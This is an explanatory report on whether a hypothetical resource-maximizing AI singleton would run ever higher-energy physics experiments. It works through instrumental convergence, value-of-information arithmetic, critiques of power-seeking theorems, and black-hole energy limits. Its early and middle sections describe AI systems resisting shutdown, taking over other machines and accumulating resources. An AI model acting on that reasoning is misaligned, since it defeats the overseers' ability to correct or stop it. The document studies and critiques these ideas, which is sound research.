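# The instrumental value of fundamental physics knowledge to a resource-maximizing AI

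## The argument and the background it needs

An artificial intelligence that cares only about resources might have reason to build a larger particle collider. A collider drives particles into one another at very high speed, so that physicists can learn from the debris what matter consists of and which forces act on it. People build colliders mostly out of curiosity. An AI with no curiosity, which wanted only as much matter, energy and computing power as it could get, might build one in the hope of finding something useful. Earlier discoveries about the structure of matter led to the transistor and to nuclear power. If the AI expected another discovery of that size, it might look for it at higher and higher energies, even if some of the experiments were dangerous.

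No resource-maximizing AI exists, so any answer has to come from physics and from arguments about how goal-directed machines would behave.

### Why different goals lead to the same sub-goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless something counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a talk that year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that such a robot would play no more chess once switched off, so it has reason to resist shutdown. It also has reason to take over other machines, because more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with nearly every goal, including chess.

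Two further drives matter more for physics. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro pointed out that an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and then benefits for as long as it exists, so it has reason to find such improvements early. He also expected agents to develop new ways of using the resources they already have, and gave solar and fusion energy as examples. A discovery in basic physics could likewise require a single investment and bring benefits for a very long time. Both of his examples, though, apply laws that physicists have known for decades.

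Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Something has instrumental value if it is useful as a means to an agent's final goal. The thesis is that a few things have instrumental value across a very wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. If a resource-hungry AI studied particle physics, its reason would be similarly instrumental.

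Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He concluded that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would be scientifically curious, so we can't rely on curiosity to answer the opening question. A very intelligent agent may have no interest in the structure of spacetime for its own sake, and would then study it only if doing so helped it achieve its goals.

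Bostrom thought that even an agent with modest aims would keep acquiring resources, at least if it had no rivals. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that plan the planet's affairs better, or to build defences around it. Obtaining that matter would take far fewer resources once the agent could launch a single probe that copies itself from star to star, so even a small benefit might justify the expansion.

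He qualified the thesis's predictions. Agents that face competitors of similar power have strategic reasons that complicate those predictions, and even a lone superintelligence could reach its goals by plans that no human would think of, he wrote, possibly exploiting "as-yet undiscovered physical phenomena". The whole argument about colliders develops from this passing remark.

### The agent in question

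A resource-maximizing AI, as this report uses the term, has a final goal that it can always meet better by controlling more matter, energy and computation. Examples are an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants to maximize the computing capacity of the universe. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2014), includes the second goal among those that seem possible to define rigorously in physical terms.

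Tegmark took goals of this kind seriously because an AI that learns more about the world may find that a goal its makers gave it refers to nothing. His example is an AI told to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven, which then concludes that there are no souls. In his view, the only goals people can program today that are sure to survive such learning are ones stated purely in physical quantities. If he is right, a resource-maximizing AI can study fundamental physics with little risk that its own goal will turn out to refer to nothing, though it might have to restate "matter" or "energy" in the terms of a better theory.

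It also helps to assume that the agent is a singleton, meaning a single decision-making agent at the highest level with no serious rival. A singleton doesn't need to win an arms race or gain prestige, so any reason it has to build a collider must come from its goal, which it has time to pursue.

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and Bostrom noted that this will eventually carry the remaining galaxies out of reach of any probe. If current cosmology is right, the agent's endowment, all the matter and energy it can ever reach and use, is therefore finite. Once the agent has claimed what it can, it can do better only by getting more out of each kilogram or by finding that current cosmology is wrong. Either way, it would want to know how much improvement physics allows.

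### What physicists know and what they do not

Fundamental physics is the study of basic particles, forces and spacetime. It does not include working out what known laws imply for complicated matter such as a battery or a brain. Its central theory is the Standard Model, which covers the known elementary particles and three of the four forces. Matter consists of quarks and leptons, such as the electron. Other particles carry the forces. The photon carries electromagnetism, gluons carry the strong force that binds atomic nuclei, and the W and Z bosons carry the weak force behind some kinds of radioactive decay. The Higgs boson, which experimenters at the European laboratory CERN found in 2012, belongs to a field that gives many other particles their mass. The model does not include gravity, which physicists describe with general relativity, Einstein's theory of curved spacetime.

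The Standard Model agrees with all subatomic data so far, according to *Fundamental or Composite?* (2026). *The 2027-2034 Vision for Nuclear Physics in Canada* (2026) reports that colliders have produced no new particle beyond the Higgs and that precise low-energy measurements have found no clear departure from the model. Physicists still consider the theory incomplete. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (Turyshev, 2025) lists several observed facts it leaves unexplained, including neutrino masses and the surplus of matter over antimatter. Three gaps are especially relevant to an agent interested in resources.

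Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, and no particle in the Standard Model fits it. The evidence for it is gravitational. Galaxies rotate too fast for their visible matter alone to hold them together, and *Multi-Hadron Scattering from Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics* (2026) also cites the radiation left over from the early universe and the Bullet Cluster, a pair of colliding galaxy clusters.

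Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. It accounts for about 70% of the universe's energy density. Dark matter accounts for most of the rest, leaving only about 5% for ordinary matter, which includes everything people have ever touched or seen. One natural candidate for dark energy is the energy of empty space, but the simple theoretical estimate of that energy exceeds the observed value by about 120 orders of magnitude.

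The remaining gap is quantum gravity. General relativity and quantum theory each work well in their own domains, but physicists have no satisfactory theory that joins them. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) also points out that there is no evidence yet that gravity is quantum at all.

Physicists found these gaps without needing collider results. Astronomers discovered dark matter and dark energy with telescopes, and theorists found the problem of quantum gravity by comparing two successful theories.

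### Energy and distance

Physicists measure the energy of particles in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a gap of one volt. Higher energies reveal smaller things because every particle behaves as a wave, and a wave passes over details much shorter than its own wavelength. This is why no ordinary microscope can show a single atom: visible light is too coarse. As a particle's energy rises its wavelength shrinks. For particles moving close to the speed of light, the smallest distance they can probe is about

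d ≈ ħc / E

where E is the energy, c is the speed of light and ħ is the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects. The product ħc is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ eV·m, so ten times the energy gives access to one tenth of the distance.

A collision can also create new particles. Energy can turn into mass, according to E = mc², so two particles that collide with enough energy can produce a heavier one that ordinary matter does not contain. The energy available to make new particles is called the collision energy, and a collision cannot produce a particle whose mass requires more energy than this.

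| Energy (eV) | What belongs to this energy | Distance ħc/E (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | Chemistry: making and breaking bonds between atoms | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| about 10⁶ | Nuclear reactions, per particle in the nucleus | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| about 10⁹ | The mass of a proton | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1.25 × 10¹¹ | The mass of the Higgs boson | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10¹³ | Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (design energy) | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
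| 1.2 × 10²⁸ | The Planck energy | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ |

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring at CERN near Geneva, is the most powerful collider yet built. The table somewhat overstates its effective collision energy, because a proton is a bundle of quarks and gluons that share its energy. When two protons meet, usually only one constituent of each collides, with perhaps a tenth of the total energy.

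The Planck energy is the scale at which quantum effects of gravity should become strong. It equals √(ħc⁵/G), the only combination of ħ, c and Newton's gravitational constant G that has units of energy. This is about two billion joules, roughly the heat from burning a car's full tank of petrol. Although a civilization uses far more energy than this, it is an enormous amount for a single pair of particles.

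The Large Hadron Collider reaches energies thirteen powers of ten above those of chemistry. The Planck energy is almost fifteen powers of ten above the collider's, and no accelerator has probed the range between them. New particles may exist anywhere in that range, or there may be none.

### The argument in five premises

With this background the argument is short.

1. The agent values knowledge that improves how it gains or uses resources.
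2. Undiscovered physics may allow a large improvement.
3. The agent cannot find out by theory, simulation or observation alone.
4. The experiments that would tell it lie at ever higher energies.
5. The expected gain from those experiments exceeds their cost and their danger.

Therefore the agent has an instrumental reason to keep running experiments at ever higher energies.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. Even if the argument fails, the agent might still build a collider for some narrower purpose, such as measuring a known particle more precisely.

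Premise 1 follows almost directly from instrumental convergence. Tegmark listed a better model of the world, along with better hardware and software, among the things nearly any AI would have an incentive to seek, and he took improving that model to include learning how the world works. How much of that learning would be worth the resources it takes is an open question, since Bostrom allowed that some information is useless to an agent and that a singleton might decline to develop some technologies.

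Premise 2 is easy to grant because almost anything "may" be true of laws that nobody has found, but the argument requires a chance of improvement large enough to influence a decision. Kent sees no plausible reason to expect new sources of energy from particle physics, and says that nearly all serious ideas about what lies beyond the Standard Model support this view. He thinks a transformation of computing is more plausible, if experiments one day reveal a theory deeper than quantum mechanics. However, Kent was writing about what people might discover in the next few decades, and an agent that plans over billions of years can wait much longer for a return.

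Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is about whether the agent needs new experiments at all. A superintelligence might learn far more from existing data than physicists have, or build better telescopes, which have often led to unexpected discoveries. Premise 4 assumes the agent does need experiments and is about what kind. For example, the Planck energy is the natural place to study quantum gravity, but physicists have proposed a low-energy test. They would place two small masses near each other and see whether gravitational attraction alone can entangle them, that is, link their quantum states in a way that, on the standard view, a classical field could not. Kent reports that the experiment is beyond present technology, though much closer to feasible than earlier proposals that relied on Planck-energy effects. He also thinks the early hope that it would give a clear answer with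 almost no extra assumptions was too optimistic.

The phrase "ever higher" in premise 4 allows the argument to repeat. An experiment that finds nothing at one energy does not rule out a discovery at ten times that energy, so an agent that accepts the reasoning once can apply it again after every failure. Only premise 5 can end the repetition, because at some point the next experiment may use more resources than the agent expects to gain from it.

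The costs include the machines, which become extremely expensive near the Planck energy. The dangers include vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the scientific literature on the far future, describes the idea that advanced communities might trigger it, presumably by accident, through experiments at very high energy. Experts disagree about whether anyone could. In the survey reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), some respondents gave a probability of zero even for arbitrarily advanced technology. One argument was that the early universe was so hot that it would already have triggered the decay. Five respondents put the probability at 90% or higher, arguing that a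 sufficiently motivated civilization with unlimited technology could do anything physical law permits. The danger would matter even to an agent that cared nothing for living things, since vacuum decay would destroy the endowment it ran the experiment to improve.

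## When knowledge is worth having to an agent that only wants resources

Premise 1 is that the agent values knowledge that improves how it gains or uses resources. Stated this loosely, the premise is hard to deny, but the case for a larger collider depends on how much the agent would give up for a particular piece of knowledge. For some pieces, it would give up nothing. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen, has a standard way to calculate this amount.

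### The value of information

Suppose the agent can build only one power plant and must choose between two designs. The first, which it already understands, would yield 100 units of energy. The second relies on an untested theory in physics, and would yield 150 units if the theory is true and nothing if it is false. The agent considers the theory 20% likely to be true. On average the second design would yield 0.2 × 150 = 30 units, so the agent does better with the first.

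An experiment could test the theory before construction starts. There is a 20% chance that it confirms the theory, in which case the agent builds the new design and gets 150 units. Otherwise the agent builds the known design and gets 100. The average is 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 100 = 110 units, which is 10 more than the agent could expect without the experiment, so it should spend at most 10 units on the experiment.

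In general, the value of information is the expected result of the best choice made with the information, minus the expected result of the best choice made without it:

VOI = Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the possible results of the experiment, and P(eₖ) is the probability of each. EU(a) is the expected utility of an act a, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. EU(a | eₖ) is the expected utility of a once the agent has learned eₖ, and "max" is the highest expected utility among the available acts. For a resource-maximizing AI, the simplest measure of utility is the quantity of resources.

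Suppose the agent now improves the known design until it yields 145 units. It can expect 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 145 = 146 units with the experiment and 145 without it, so the same experiment is now worth 1 unit. If the known design reached 150, the experiment would be worth nothing, because the new design would yield no more than the known one. New physics is therefore worth less to an agent as its engineering with known physics improves, and how much less depends on how far known physics allows that engineering to improve.

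Experiments seldom give certain answers, and their value falls quickly as they become less reliable. If the experiment in the earlier example, where the known design yields 100, gives the right answer only 90% of the time, a positive result would raise the agent's credence in the theory to about 0.69. That is just enough to make the new design the better bet, and the experiment is worth 1 unit, compared with 10 for a perfect one. At 80% reliability, a positive result would raise the credence only to 0.5. The agent would still build the known design, so the experiment is worth nothing. But two independent experiments of this quality are worth 3.2 units together, because two positive results would change the decision. An agent could therefore have reason to start a research programme in which no single experiment would be worth running alone.

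Research can also be worth doing when it is unlikely to succeed, if enough is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that some discovery would double what it gets from its whole endowment. Knowing for certain would then be worth a millionth of the endowment, or a thousand galaxies if the endowment were a billion.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that getting free information before making a choice never lowers an agent's expected utility. The information raises expected utility if there is any chance that it will change the choice. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this idea in the 1920s in notes that he never published, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

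Skyrms gives the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*, and it is short enough to show with the two power plants. Each entry below is a yield multiplied by its probability.

| | Theory true | Theory false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known design | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 100 |
| New design | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 30 |
| Larger entry in each column | 30 | 80 | 110 |

An agent that chooses now has to take a whole row, and the better row adds up to 100. If it waits for the result, it can take the larger entry in each column, which adds up to 110. Whatever the numbers, this total can't be smaller than the best row's total. The two are equal when one row is best in every column, and in that case the experiment can't change the decision.

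The theorem rests on idealizations, some of which a collider would violate. One is that the information is free, meaning that getting it uses up nothing the agent values. A collider takes matter and energy to build and time to run, and its data occupy computers that could be doing something else. If the experiment on the power plant uses up 11 units, the agent should skip it, even though the result would be useful.

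The theorem also assumes that the experiment doesn't alter what it investigates. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello, of the comedy duo Abbott and Costello, has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up beforehand by lighting it to check that it is dry. A collision that set off vacuum decay would likewise destroy the endowment, so the agent has to take even a small chance of it into account.

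Another assumption is that the agent is certain it will respond well to what it learns. Skyrms describes a prisoner who has no use for an experiment because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of the result. An AI that rewrites its own software would need good reason to trust the version that reads the results.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent has an exact credence in every theory. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such agents. This could matter for physics at untested energies, where an agent may have no good reason to set its credence in the new theory at 0.2 instead of 0.002. The experiment is worth 10 units at the higher credence but only 0.1 units at the lower one.

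The theorem can even fail for an agent that wants nothing but paperclips. In an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, predictors who are never wrong have examined the program of an AI called Sia. If they foresaw that she would later hand over one paperclip, they have already given her 100. They will tell her what they predicted unless she gives them 90 paperclips. Suppose Sia follows evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how glad the agent would be to learn that it had performed them. If she learns the prediction, she will have no reason to hand anything over, so the predictors will have foreseen that and given her nothing. If she stays ignorant, she will hand over the one paperclip, because doing so is a sign that she has received the 100, and she comes out 9 ahead. She therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, unless she can commit in advance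 to handing over the one. This exception has little bearing on colliders, because the behavior of protons doesn't depend on a prediction of what the experimenter will do with the data, and a singleton has no rival in a position to exploit its knowledge.

In other respects the theorem holds more widely than the textbook version suggests. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends it to evidence that leaves the agent unsure what it has observed. Skyrms shows that it holds for almost any change of belief that the agent regards beforehand as real learning, including one that comes from thought alone. So an agent has the same kind of reason to think harder about old data as to collect new data, and thinking may use far fewer resources.

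### What Bostrom claimed about knowledge and technology

Bostrom expected agents to value many kinds of information, since better information tends to lead to better decisions. In a note, he cited the formula for the value of information and concluded from it that information has zero value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. He saw no general reason to expect an agent to seek knowledge that is useless to it.

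Nick Bostrom gives several examples of knowledge or intelligence that an agent could do without. If an agent's probabilities contradict one another, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker loses little by leaving the contradictions alone. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A resource-maximizing AI might similarly dismantle its capacity for physics research once it had settled on designs that no plausible discovery would lead it to replace.

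Bostrom described one situation in which an agent would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent. The agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which would give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. A resource-maximizing AI fits this description while it is still competing. Once it is a singleton, it already has that advantage, and further knowledge is worth acquiring only if it improves the AI's use of its endowment enough to justify the resources spent acquiring it.

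His treatment of technology is similar. Better technology, in his sense, means more efficient ways of turning given inputs into outputs that the agent values, and an agent has to set the benefits against the cost of obtaining the technology, learning to use it and fitting it in with what exists. He thought a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect whatever helped it shape the world, probably including self-replicating space probes and very precise manufacturing. Then, in another note, he turned the question round and listed reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped:

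- It foresees no use for the technology.
- Development would cost too much for the expected benefit, perhaps because the singleton heavily discounts the future.
- One of its final values requires it to abstain.
- It isn't certain that it will remain stable, and the technology could threaten its stability or make the consequences of a break-up worse.
- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology.

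An agent that values only resources has no final value that requires abstention, but instability could be a serious concern. If the agent's parts occupied many galaxies, messages between them could take millions of years, and their aims might diverge. Bostrom gives the example of a world government that avoids easily made weapons of mass destruction in case it dissolves. A reliable method for triggering vacuum decay would be the extreme case, since any single part that had it could destroy everything. A large agent might prefer that none of its parts find out whether such a method exists. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this preference, because it concerns a single decision-maker that can count on its own future choices.

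Bostrom added that a singleton would not have unwanted arms races as a reason to develop technology. With no rival to beat, it can try safe sources of knowledge that need few resources before dangerous ones that need many. It may still have some reason to hurry, because galaxies keep receding out of reach and it cannot recover fuel burned in a less efficient power plant.

### Curiosity as a final goal

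The formula for the value of information assumes, as Bostrom noted, that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, but some agents might. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has described mathematically what he calls knowledge-seeking agents, whose only reward is learning about their environment. Bostrom also allowed that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that valued scientific curiosity. Elon Musk's company xAI announced at its launch in 2023 that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, though a company's mission doesn't automatically become the final goal of the systems it builds.

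A curious agent would value the power-plant experiment differently. If it measures learning in bits, the standard unit of information, the answer to a question with odds of 20 to 80 gives it about 0.72 bits on average. That figure stays the same when the known design improves from 100 units to 145, while the amount of resources a resource-maximizing AI would give up for the answer falls by nine tenths. The curious agent would rather settle a question with even odds, which gives it a full bit, even if the answer is useless.

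A curious agent would also need much less reason to build a collider. Premise 2, that undiscovered physics may allow a large improvement in resources, would be irrelevant to it, because it would value discovering an unexplained particle for its own sake. It would still want energy and computers to make further discoveries, and it would have its own reason to avoid vacuum decay, which would end all learning. The curious agent and the resource-maximizing agent might be hard to tell apart while research kept producing useful discoveries. Once discoveries stopped being useful, only the curious agent would have a reason to continue.

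### Limited goals and impatience

A resource-maximizing AI always values more resources, but an agent with a limited goal may have no use for the same experiment. If it needs 100 units of energy and gains nothing from more, the known design is already enough. If it needs 120 units and anything less is useless, the known design can't help, so it has no better option than the new design even if the experiment would show that the new design will fail. In both cases the information is worth nothing.

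Bostrom extended his argument about modest aims to an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Even after making them, it can't be certain that it has counted correctly or that each one meets the specifications, so it may keep acquiring resources to test them repeatedly, as long as no other action has higher expected utility. Yet the same reasoning would keep this AI away from dangerous physics experiments. If it must keep the paperclips in existence and its chance of failure is already at most one in a billion, no discovery can raise its chance of success by more than a billionth. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the paperclips would lower its chance of success by about a thousand times that amount.

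Unlimited goals create the reverse problem. If an agent values every extra unit equally and assigns even a tiny probability to a theory on which its resources are infinite, the formula can imply that finding out whether the theory is true is worth any amount of resources. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should let very small probabilities of enormous gains govern its choices. The strength of the argument for colliders depends partly on whether the agent is designed to do so.

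Impatience matters as well. An agent with a discount rate gives less weight to results the later they come. Suppose an experiment costs 1,000 units today and is certain, after a thousand years of further work, to raise the agent's income by 100 units a year for ever. If g is the yearly gain, T the delay and r the discount rate, the gain is worth

(g / r) × e^(−rT)

in today's units. With a discount rate of 0.1% a year this comes to about 37,000 units, and the experiment is a bargain. With a rate of 1% it comes to less than half a unit.

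Bostrom argued that discounting the future would not stop an agent from expanding through space, because the agent would discount the resources spent on launching the next probe by the same factor as the resources gained from it. This doesn't hold for research whose benefits come long after the resources are spent, because the agent discounts the benefits much more. If the benefits come a thousand years after an experiment, postponing the experiment doesn't help, because it delays the benefits by just as long. An impatient agent might therefore settle the galaxy and still neglect fundamental physics.

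### The critics of instrumental convergence

All of this assumes that we know the agent's goal. Instrumental convergence is a stronger claim about agents whose goals we don't know, and it has drawn serious criticism.

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom joined, because something can be valuable for an agent to have without being rational for it to pursue. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the probability of failure. For experiments, this is the difference between the value of the information and that value minus what the agent gives up to get it. Gallow also doesn't accept that costs must be low for a superintelligence, since a cost is whatever the agent would rather avoid, and that depends on its desires. Costs and gains are at least easy to compare for a resource-maximizing AI, because both are amounts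 of resources.

Gallow then supposes that Sia's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which acts she would prefer. Given any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, some biases appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. For Sia, an act with one certain outcome is as good as that outcome, which may be very good or very bad. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of their values, and averages tend to lie in the middle. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

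Gallow takes this as some reason to think Sia is less likely to pursue cognitive or technological enhancement, since the results of both are hard to predict. An experiment has the same drawback, because the agent can't know beforehand what it will find or which design it will then build. But a second bias, towards choices that lead to further choices, would favour any discovery that opens up new technologies. This bias is unrelated to safety. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she will probably play, because playing leads to more possible plans.

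A series of increasingly dangerous experiments has much the same structure as Gallow's game. But a resource-maximizing AI doesn't have random desires. It would count each pull of the trigger as a one-in-six chance of losing its endowment, and would play only for an enormous prize. Gallow's results therefore don't refute premise 1, which concerns such an agent. They undercut any attempt to extend the argument to superintelligence in general, since they give no reason to think an arbitrary superintelligence is likely to study physics.

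Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis further into three claims, each harder to establish than the one before. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals. "Goal Pursuit" adds that many agents would probably seek those things, and "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would do so to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Similarly, premise 1 doesn't establish the conclusion about colliders. Even if an agent found physics useful and did some, it might not go on to ever higher energies if doing so were dangerous.

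Thorstad mainly criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They modelled a world as a set of states with a reward attached to each, and shuffled the rewards among the states. Under most shuffles, the agent does better if it moves to a part of the world from which it can reach more states. An agent that is shut down can't reach any other state, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

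Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of reachable states is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent will want. It may be a poor guide to the value of physics knowledge too. A new force or particle might let the agent arrange matter in countless new ways without yielding any more energy, and a resource-maximizing AI would have no use for those arrangements.

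Other objections concern the kind of AI that people are likely to build. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers and treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity yet unable to grasp or respond to moral reasons. If he is right, people may be unlikely to build a resource-maximizing AI, but that would not change how such an AI would value knowledge of physics if somebody did build one.

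A long research programme also needs an agent that keeps its goal until the results come in. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals, while Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires favour preserving those desires in many decisions. An agent that expected its goal to change would have less reason to spend resources on discoveries it could use only after the change.

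Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original thesis. He treats information, like resources, as a way of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. The claim often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. He finds it more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a singleton is the clearest example. His argument gives some reason to expect singletons with quite different goals to want knowledge as well, but it doesn't show how many resources any of them would spend on the next experiment.

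## How much energy new physics could add

Premise 2 is that undiscovered physics may let the agent gain or use resources much more effectively. For energy, a known physical law limits how large that improvement can be.

### The mass-energy ceiling

Matter of mass m contains energy E = mc², and no process can get more than this out of its fuel. One kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much as the electricity a large nuclear reactor generates in three years. New physics might give the agent a better way to release this energy. It couldn't increase the amount unless some process violated energy conservation, and no experiment has found one.

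In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) rated ten processes by the share of their fuel's mass-energy they turn into usable energy. The right-hand column below shows how his figures compare with standard values. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors around a star or other bright object that captures its light.

| Process | Tegmark's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Digesting a candy bar | 0.00000001% | About 20 million joules per kilogram, or 0.00000002% |
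| Burning coal | 0.00000003% | Agrees |
| Burning petrol | 0.00000005% | Agrees |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.08% | 0.09%, part of it lost as neutrinos |
| Dyson sphere until the Sun dies | 0.08% | 0.07% for ten billion years at the Sun's present output |
| Fusion of hydrogen to helium | 0.7% | 0.71% |
| Spinning black hole | 29% | 1 − 1/√2 = 29.3% |
| Dyson sphere around a quasar | 42% | 1 − 1/√3 = 42.3% |
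| Sphaleron engine | 50%? | A guess, as the question mark shows |
| Black-hole evaporation | 90% | Only for very large, very slow black holes |

The table's figures are largely accurate. Its figure for the candy bar is correct, but the book's text gives a ten-trillionth, which is a thousand times too small. The figures for coal and petrol leave out the mass of the oxygen used in burning. Including it would reduce petrol's share to less than a quarter of the value shown.

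Nuclear reactions release so little of their fuel's mass as energy because they rearrange protons and neutrons without destroying any. Protons and neutrons are baryons, particles made of three quarks, and in every reaction observed so far, the number of baryons minus the number of antibaryons stays the same. The energy comes only from small differences in how tightly nuclei are bound. Even fusing hydrogen all the way to iron, whose nuclei have the least mass per baryon, would release only about 0.9% of the hydrogen's mass as energy. Easier ways to start fusion, such as using muons as a catalyst, would not change that figure.

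Annihilating antimatter with matter would convert 100% of their mass to energy. But as far as astronomers can tell, there is no large natural supply of antimatter, and making it takes at least as much energy as it returns. The agent could use it to store energy very compactly.

### Power from black holes

A black hole avoids the baryon problem. Matter that falls in adds to the hole's mass, spin and electric charge, and the number of baryons it contained no longer matters. The agent can collect energy from matter as it falls in, from the hole's spin, or from the radiation the hole emits as it evaporates.

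Gas that falls towards a black hole usually has some sideways motion, so it settles into a rotating disk. The inner parts orbit faster than the outer parts, and turbulence turns some of this motion into heat, which makes the gas shine. As the gas loses energy, it spirals inward to the innermost stable orbit, then falls in without releasing much more energy. Astronomers call this process accretion, and the brightest examples are quasars, around giant black holes at the centres of galaxies.

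The energy released by gas spiraling into a black hole depends on where the innermost stable orbit lies. Around a black hole with no spin, gas in that orbit still has √(8/9), or 94.3%, of its original energy, so the disk has radiated 5.7%. Spin lets the gas orbit closer in. Around a black hole that spins as fast as general relativity allows, the gas has 1/√3, or 58%, of its original energy left when it drops in, so the disk has radiated 42%.

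Real quasars probably average around 10%, based on comparisons of the light they have emitted with the mass of the black holes they left behind. The physicist Kip Thorne calculated in 1974 that a black hole swallows some of its own disk's light, which keeps its spin slightly below the maximum and the yield near 30%. An agent would have to exceed this natural limit to reach 42%, and Tegmark thinks magnetic fields might allow it to get even more. The process is also slow, because the outward push of the light limits how fast gas can fall in. At 42%, a hole needs about 200 million years to take in its own mass. A patient agent could accept that pace. Anders Sandberg, who studies the far future, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a civilization could live on accretion after the stars had burned out, until protons decayed, which he put at more than 10³⁶ years from now.

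A black hole's spin is a separate store of energy. The hole's horizon is the surface from inside which nothing escapes. The horizon's area fixes part of the hole's mass, called the irreducible mass, which no classical process can reduce. For a hole with the maximum spin, the irreducible mass is 1/√2 of the total, or 71%, and the other 29% is rotational energy.

Roger Penrose showed in 1969 how to extract a spinning black hole's rotational energy. The ergosphere is a region just outside the hole where space is dragged around so fast that nothing can stay still. Some orbits there have negative energy as measured from far away. If an object splits in two inside the ergosphere, one piece can enter such an orbit and fall in while the other escapes with more energy than the whole object brought. The hole loses that extra energy and spins more slowly.

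This is difficult in practice. *Fifty years of energy extraction from rotating black hole*, a 2019 review, finds that one such event gains at most 21% of the energy sent in, and less than 2% if the hole has half the maximum spin. The two pieces must also fly apart at more than half the speed of light. According to *Rotating black holes* (2025), many repetitions could extract up to the full 29%, after which the hole would stop rotating. *Selected topics on* (2025) summarizes a study, led by scientists at the astrophysics network ICRANet, that disputes this because each event also increases the irreducible mass, so some of the rotational energy can never be extracted. The full 29% is therefore the yield of an ideal process. How close engineers could come to it depends on the method. *Thermodynamic optimization of a Penrose process* (2015) finds that the losses of an optimized version are practically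 irrelevant for black holes of astronomical size.

Magnetic fields offer a better method. In the Blandford–Znajek process, a spinning black hole acts somewhat like a dynamo and drives energy outward along magnetic field lines. *Geometry-Induced Termination of the Repetitive Penrose Process in Rotating Simpson-Visser Black Holes* (2026) describes this process as the standard account of how real black holes lose spin energy electromagnetically. For charged particles in a magnetic field, the energy output can exceed the energy sent in. The extra energy comes from the hole's spin, so the ceiling still applies.

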